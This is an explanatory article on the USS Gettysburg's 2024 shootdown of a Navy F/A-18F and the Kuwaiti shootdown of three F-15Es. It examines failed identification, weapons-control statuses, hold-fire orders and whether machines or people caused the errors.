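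Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the night from the Navy's 152-page command investigation. The times below are GMT. The ship fired early on December 22, local time in the Red Sea.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The carrier launches its strikes |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the data network that connects the ships and jets, is down |
| Later that evening | The defending jets start returning to the carrier |
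| 23:25 to 23:26 | The Gettysburg fires one SM-2 missile at each of two returning jets and hits one |
| 23:25 | A military lawyer on the strike group's staff notices friendly symbols where the display had shown an enemy cruise missile, and a voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" |
| Until about 23:30 | The staff's battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, gives no order to stop |

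The Gettysburg hit an F/A-18F Super Hornet that had been refueling other aircraft. Its crew saw the missile climb and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone they had also been looking for. Then the missile turned toward them, and they ejected just before it struck. The other jet the ship fired at had recently taken fuel from the tanker. Its pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The ship also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

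*Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (Task & Purpose, 2025) reports that US Central Command's initial statement mentioned only the jet that was lost. The number of aircraft lost therefore understates how often crews make this mistake. Business Insider reported that a German warship in the same campaign targeted an American MQ-9 drone in February 2024, and that its missiles failed to reach the drone only because the ship's radar system malfunctioned.

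### Why the crew did not recognize the jets

Nearly every means of identifying the jets was impaired that night. The table lists the faults reported in the press and their probable effects on the crew.

| Means of identification | What went wrong | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| The ship's main radar | The crew reduced its coverage so that a helicopter could land | Less time to watch the jets approach |
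| IFF | Replies were intermittently missing, out of date or attached to the wrong place | A friendly jet could look silent |
| Link 16 | It had failed repeatedly for weeks | The jets' reports of their own positions were unreliable |
| An E-2D Hawkeye radar plane overhead | Its radar had a fault | Fewer independent checks on the ship's picture |
| The air defense plan | The air wing's briefing did not reach every unit, and the cruiser's crew did not understand the plan | The crew did not know when or how the jets would return |

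The last row matters as much as the electronics, because a crew without working IFF can identify aircraft procedurally only if it knows the plan. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Gettysburg had not taken part in planning the strikes, and that sailors in its combat information center, the room where a warship's crew directs combat, did not understand how the aircraft would leave and return. Those sailors were also changing shifts as the jets came back.

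The crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, so nearly any remaining track looked hostile. In an invented example, three friendly jets and one enemy missile are approaching a ship, and losing a jet would be as bad as letting the missile through. The crew should then fire only at a track that is at least 50 percent likely to be hostile. Without other evidence, each track has a 25 percent chance of being the missile, so the crew should keep checking. But if the crew thinks the jets have landed, the chance that any track is hostile will appear to be 100 percent, and the same cautious rule will allow the crew to fire on a friendly jet.

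TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that the watch team did not know the IFF was failing. The team therefore probably treated a missing reply as evidence that the jets were hostile, when it could otherwise have discounted it. The Aviationist reported that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with the malfunctions it describes. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system since the incident.

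The Navy put more weight on training. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a lack of joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning sailors did not speak up firmly enough when something looked wrong. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refueling ships had also cut a planned 10-day group exercise to two days.

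### Would a stricter order have saved the jets?

Hodges decided to fire. Navy investigators called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent," according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They thought it was wrong given all the information available to him, though they also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the crew should have recognized the jets as friendly from "multiple data points." The low speed of a jet about to land may have been one of them, since most anti-ship cruise missiles fly much faster.

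Weapons free would have permitted the shots, but weapons tight would have permitted them only if someone had identified the jets as hostile. Accounts differ on whether anyone had. The Aviationist reported that the jets appeared on the ship's screens as unknown contacts, which the crew believed to be enemy missiles. Air Force Times also reported that the crew had tagged the jets "unknown," but it said one track was falsely identified as an anti-ship cruise missile. Under weapons tight, someone should have had to stop and justify changing the "unknown" label, but if a sailor had already changed it, the shot would have been permitted.

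Weapons hold might not have stopped a crew that believed cruise missiles were heading for its ship, because the crew could have fired in self-defense. No press account reports that Hodges claimed self-defense. Asking for permission might not have helped much either, because the Gettysburg ran air defense for the whole group, and the request could have gone to people looking at the same faulty picture. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that the ship's sailors would have staffed both its own air defense stations and those for the force.

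A stricter status might have helped if commanders had imposed it hours or days earlier because of the ship's poor equipment. For example, they could have required another ship or the carrier to confirm each of the Gettysburg's targets until its IFF worked reliably. But they would have needed to know about the faults, and TWZ said the crew did not properly report them up the chain of command. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk the strike group had accumulated. Such a restriction would still have had to leave the crew some right to defend itself, or the ship might have been helpless against the cruise missiles the Houthis were firing.

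After the Gettysburg started shooting, the relevant order was hold fire. The investigators found that the battle watch captain "did not negate an engagement" or order the ship to hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. The word "negate" suggests that the group used a form of decentralized control, in which the ship could fire unless a superior objected.

A hold fire order would probably have come too late for the tanker, because the staff learned of the mistake only after the ship had fired. It might have prevented the near miss with the other jet. According to Task & Purpose, the investigators thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the Gettysburg from firing on that jet. The admiral would have had about a minute to do so. TWZ also reported that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so an order might not have been enough.

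Someone aboard may have stopped the second missile anyway. AP (2025) reported that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, while the aviators said they saw its motor burn out and it passed just behind them and came down in the sea. Both accounts could be true, because a missile could behave that way after the ship stopped guiding it. If AP is right, the crew did what a hold fire order requires without an order from the strike group's staff.

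### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Central Command announced that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot down three F-15Es during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Kuwait accepted responsibility. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) reports that Central Command's statement gave the time as 23:03 US Eastern time on March 1, which was 07:03 on March 2 in Kuwait.

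Many people first assumed that surface-to-air missiles had hit the three U.S. F-15s. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the pilot of one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S* (2026). The Journal relied on three people familiar with the initial findings, and Reuters could not verify their account, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. Central Command declined to say whether Kuwaiti planes were involved.

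The physical evidence gives the Journal's account some support. In videos, at least one F-15E spins toward the ground with its tail fins destroyed and its engines on fire. This damage fits a small missile fired from behind better than a large one fired from the ground, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, which drew on TWZ's analysis. The survival of all six crew members also suggests a small missile. If the pilot used heat-seeking missiles, the Americans may have had no warning, because these missiles do not need radar guidance.

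Central Command's wording could include a fighter, since fighters can be part of a country's air defenses. A Kuwaiti pilot follows Kuwaiti orders, and it is not publicly known whether Kuwait had adopted the American statuses for that operation or who authorized the shots.

According to the Journal's sources, Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had recently killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba. Antena 3, citing the same sources, reported that the Kuwaitis declared the F-15Es hostile when the jets appeared on radar. If so, weapons tight would have allowed the pilot to fire. Under weapons hold, whoever declared the jets hostile might have given the order to fire.

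Infostart's *Iráni háború* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti fighters were flying to stop drones. A separate, looser status for drones could have contributed to the mistake if the pilot or a controller mistook the jets for drones. There is no public evidence that Kuwait had such a status, and an F-15E is much larger and usually much faster than an Iranian attack drone. The sun had risen by 07:03, so the pilot might have been able to check by eye, depending on the distance and the weather. Iran has also flown twin-tailed fighters, which a pilot could confuse with an F-15E from some angles.

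One pilot would have had to launch three times, and each launch was another chance to notice the mistake. Between shots, a direct order to stop would have been more useful than a change of status, but headquarters could give one only if it could reach the pilot and already knew that the jets were American. According to Aktuálně.cz, investigators were checking whether the jets' IFF worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the jets' planned routes and whether the two forces could communicate. They were also considering interference from the many radars and jammers in the area.

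The results of that investigation do not appear to be public. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, September 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service had counted the three jets among the friendly-fire losses of the war with Iran. That confirms the official classification but does not explain the mistake.

### Four possible failures

A shootdown can result from a status that is too loose, a wrong identification, a mistaken claim of self-defense or an order that does not reach the shooter. More than one of these causes may be involved, and each has a different remedy.

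| Possible failure | Gettysburg | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|
| The status was too loose | Unknown. Press accounts do not give the status | Unknown. No public account gives the status |
| The identification was wrong | Yes. The crew took jets for cruise missiles | Yes. Kuwaiti forces took American jets for enemy aircraft, according to the Journal's sources |
| The shooter invoked self-defense | Not reported, but the crew's belief about the tracks could have justified it | Not reported |
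| An order did not reach the shooter | Partly. The staff gave no order to stop for almost five minutes, and the crew ignored or missed other calls to cease fire | Unknown. Investigators were checking communications |

Wrong identification is the only failure that the public evidence establishes in both cases, but the weapons status could also have contributed to either one. If the Gettysburg was at weapons free and nobody had declared the jets hostile, the loose status would be a major cause, because weapons tight should have stopped the shots. The same would be true in Kuwait if the pilot fired at aircraft that were still unidentified. The Navy censored much of its report on the Gettysburg, so outsiders may not be able to settle the question even in that case.

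One failure can also make another more likely or harder to correct. A crew with a poor air picture is more likely to believe that it is under attack and claim self-defense. Poor communications can cause a wrong identification and also block an order to correct it. In the Gettysburg case, faults in Link 16 made the jets harder to recognize, and confusion on the voice circuits made it harder to stop the shooting.

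### Did machines or people make the mistake?

Days after the Kuwait shootdowns, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) argued that the incident was a warning about handing military judgment to machines. The argument depends partly on the claim that a Kuwaiti Patriot fired the missiles, which the article described as the general consensus. It acknowledged the Journal's report about a fighter and conceded that the public might never learn whether software, people or both were at fault.

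If the Journal's sources are right, a pilot decided to fire, so the Kuwait incident is weak evidence about automatic weapons. The Gettysburg shootdown is also poor evidence of a weapon firing automatically. Aegis can launch automatically, but the investigators attributed the decision to the captain and criticized him for it. A rule requiring a person to approve every launch would not have changed that decision.

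The Gettysburg case is better evidence about the information machines give people. Investigators found that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense. The sailors did not know that part of it was faulty. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 trusted a wrong label from its software, but the Gettysburg's display apparently left the jets unidentified, so its crew contributed more to the error.

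Task & Purpose quotes the investigators' finding that sailors and officers across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident." That supports the Navy's emphasis on training and backup. But an investigator can pick out the relevant information months later more easily than a tired crew can in minutes, when the same screens had recently shown real missiles. A clear warning that the IFF was failing might have helped the crew more than a general instruction to be skeptical.

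### When waiting costs lives

Delay can also be fatal. A cruise missile flying at 250 meters per second covers 15 kilometers in a minute. A crew that detects one 60 kilometers away can spend a minute checking what it is and still have three minutes before impact, but a crew that detects it at 15 kilometers has no time for that check. The Gettysburg's reduced radar coverage may have left its crew with less time to check. Restoring coverage earlier could have made both a mistaken shot and a late one less likely.

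Radar and other defenses did not detect the drone that struck Port Shuaiba on March 1, 2026, and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), which relayed AP's account of an Army report. No status could have helped a crew that did not know the drone was there, so the strike was not a case of soldiers waiting too long for permission to fire. The Army concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties, and its investigators neither assigned blame nor recommended discipline, as ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026) also reported. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who survived the strike, has asked Congress for an independent investigation.

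The attack may still have affected the shootdowns, because troops who have just lost people to an undetected attacker have a strong reason to fire sooner at the next track. The time between the two events is unclear. Both fall on March 1 by Washington time. If the Army used Kuwaiti dates, at least seven hours separated them, and the Kuwaitis had more time to recover and check their air picture than the press accounts suggest.

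The attack on the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf on May 17, 1987, is a clearer example of delay. An Iraqi jet fired two anti-ship missiles at the ship, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet and radioed its pilot to ask for identification, but never fired. The United States was not at war with Iraq, and American crews were used to seeing Iraqi jets pass by on their way to attack Iranian shipping. The Navy's investigators concluded that the rules of engagement had allowed the captain to defend the ship before it was hit. He already had the authority a looser status would have given him, but the crew did not recognize the threat in time to use it.
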